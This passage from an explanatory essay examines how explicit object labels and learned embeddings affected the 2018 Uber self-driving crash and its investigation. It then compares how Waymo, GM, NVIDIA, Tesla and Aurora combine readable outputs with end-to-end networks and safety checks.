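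The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it may be optimistic, but it suggests that even a warning as late as the one from Uber's software could have helped a car that braked at once. The labels left the car needing an emergency stop, which it did not attempt because of how Uber had decided to handle braking. Volvo's system also classified objects, which is further evidence that using categories did not by itself make the crash unavoidable.

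### Keeping the track when the label changes

After the crash, Uber changed its software to use an object's earlier positions even when its label changes. It also added crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians, stopped suppressing emergency braking and kept Volvo's system switched on.

Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking with more than four seconds left. According to Uber, this would have prevented the crash.

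The simulation does not show how much the longer memory contributed. The NTSB notes that the new version included other changes. It also labelled Herzberg correctly, so the simulation did not test it on the changing labels that had caused the original problem. The calculation from her walking speed is better evidence on this point. It suggests that software with the same four categories, and even the same mistaken labels, could have predicted the collision if it had kept her tracking history and given her measured motion more weight than the goal of following the lane.

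### What investigators could read

Explicit labels also helped investigators find the fault. Uber's records showed the label and predicted path at each moment, so the NTSB could see that the software had detected Herzberg but expected her to stand still or move along the next lane. Uber could then correct the rule for discarding tracks and the list of goals.

If the software had passed only latent vectors from the sensors to the steering, investigators could have learned from the records that the car failed to slow down, but not what the software had predicted the pedestrian would do. They might have recovered some of that information with a probe, as Andreoni and colleagues did for their baseline, but they would first have had to decide which concepts to look for.

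The labels were less useful for explaining the classifier itself, which is why the NTSB could offer two accounts of the missing "pedestrian" label. They also did not prevent the crash. The repeated label changes suggested that the object fitted the categories badly, much as an empty list of explanations can show that a user's vocabulary is too small. The software could have slowed the car in response, but it treated the object as new after each change. These changes were visible in the records, whereas a network that consistently swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" produces labels that look stable.

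### Vectors and objects in current cars

Developers have since given learned vectors a much larger role in driving, but several also keep explicit objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the model behind the company's driverless taxis. One network combines camera, laser and radar data into a list of objects and a set of embeddings (learned vectors). A second network, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes and can, for example, prompt the car to take another route if a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane. A world decoder then uses both networks' outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the objects and embeddings going to the decoder together.

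Waymo's embeddings carry rich information between components and let training adjust the whole model at once. Its explicit description covers objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses this description to check the car's decisions while driving, to run large simulations efficiently, and to give feedback on driving quality during training and evaluation.

The case for embeddings is that no fixed set of variables is enough to make a good driver, as Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A programmer might record a vehicle's type, speed and turn signal but leave out something that later proves crucial. A learned vector could also encode the position of a pedestrian's head, arms and legs. The article infers this from an earlier Waymo paper, since the company has published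 little about its current vectors. Explicit objects make testing easier, because engineers who know what is in a scene can check whether the system found it.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) favours a few large models because they let data determine what is relevant, "rather than brittle human priors". But it rejects a single network that turns pixels into steering commands, because people would find its decisions hard to understand. A separate system in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, gave a reason for such caution in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): even the best models hallucinate, and a car cannot undo a mistake the way a user can refresh a web page.

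Waymo's check uses traffic law to limit what the car itself may do, so it remains useful when other people break the law. Uber's design relied on forecasts that assumed everyone obeys the law, and such forecasts are not useful when someone breaks it.

General Motors describes a similar combination in *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), where the path planner receives embeddings as well as readable maps and object tracks. The embeddings let the system improve with more data without fitting all information into categories that people chose. The readable outputs help engineers and regulators understand the system's behaviour, test individual components and trace faults. They are also used in training, where the system can lose reward for colliding or crossing a boundary. Agarwal says older designs built from separate modules need less data and are easier to validate, but adapt less well to new situations.

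NVIDIA separates the two approaches more sharply, using an end-to-end network for most of the driving and a conventional safety system in parallel, which provides redundancy and limits what the car can do. Tesla has moved further from explicit modules. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference that explicit modules were much easier to debug, but that human values were very hard to write as code. Teslarati reports that Tesla still built tools to make its network interpretable and testable, including one that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions.

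The companies' accounts of their own designs don't include measurements of how much safety each kind of description adds. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but this figure is for the whole system. The readable objects may also leave out the information that determined an action. The same could happen with the named concepts in the driving model that also learned unnamed ones.

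An explicit check is also not enough if the description it uses is wrong. Uber's software assumed that an object it classed as "other" would stay where it was. A check that relied on its prediction of a stationary object in the next lane would have approved the car's path. One safeguard is to predict the movement of objects that the system cannot name. In an example from Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, a box falls from the back of a truck. The box fits none of the software's categories, so the software tags it as a generic object, but it still estimates where the box will go and the vehicle stops. Aurora's *Seeing with Superhuman Clarity* describes a network that keeps refining each object's position, speed and orientation using both raw sensor data and higher-level detections.
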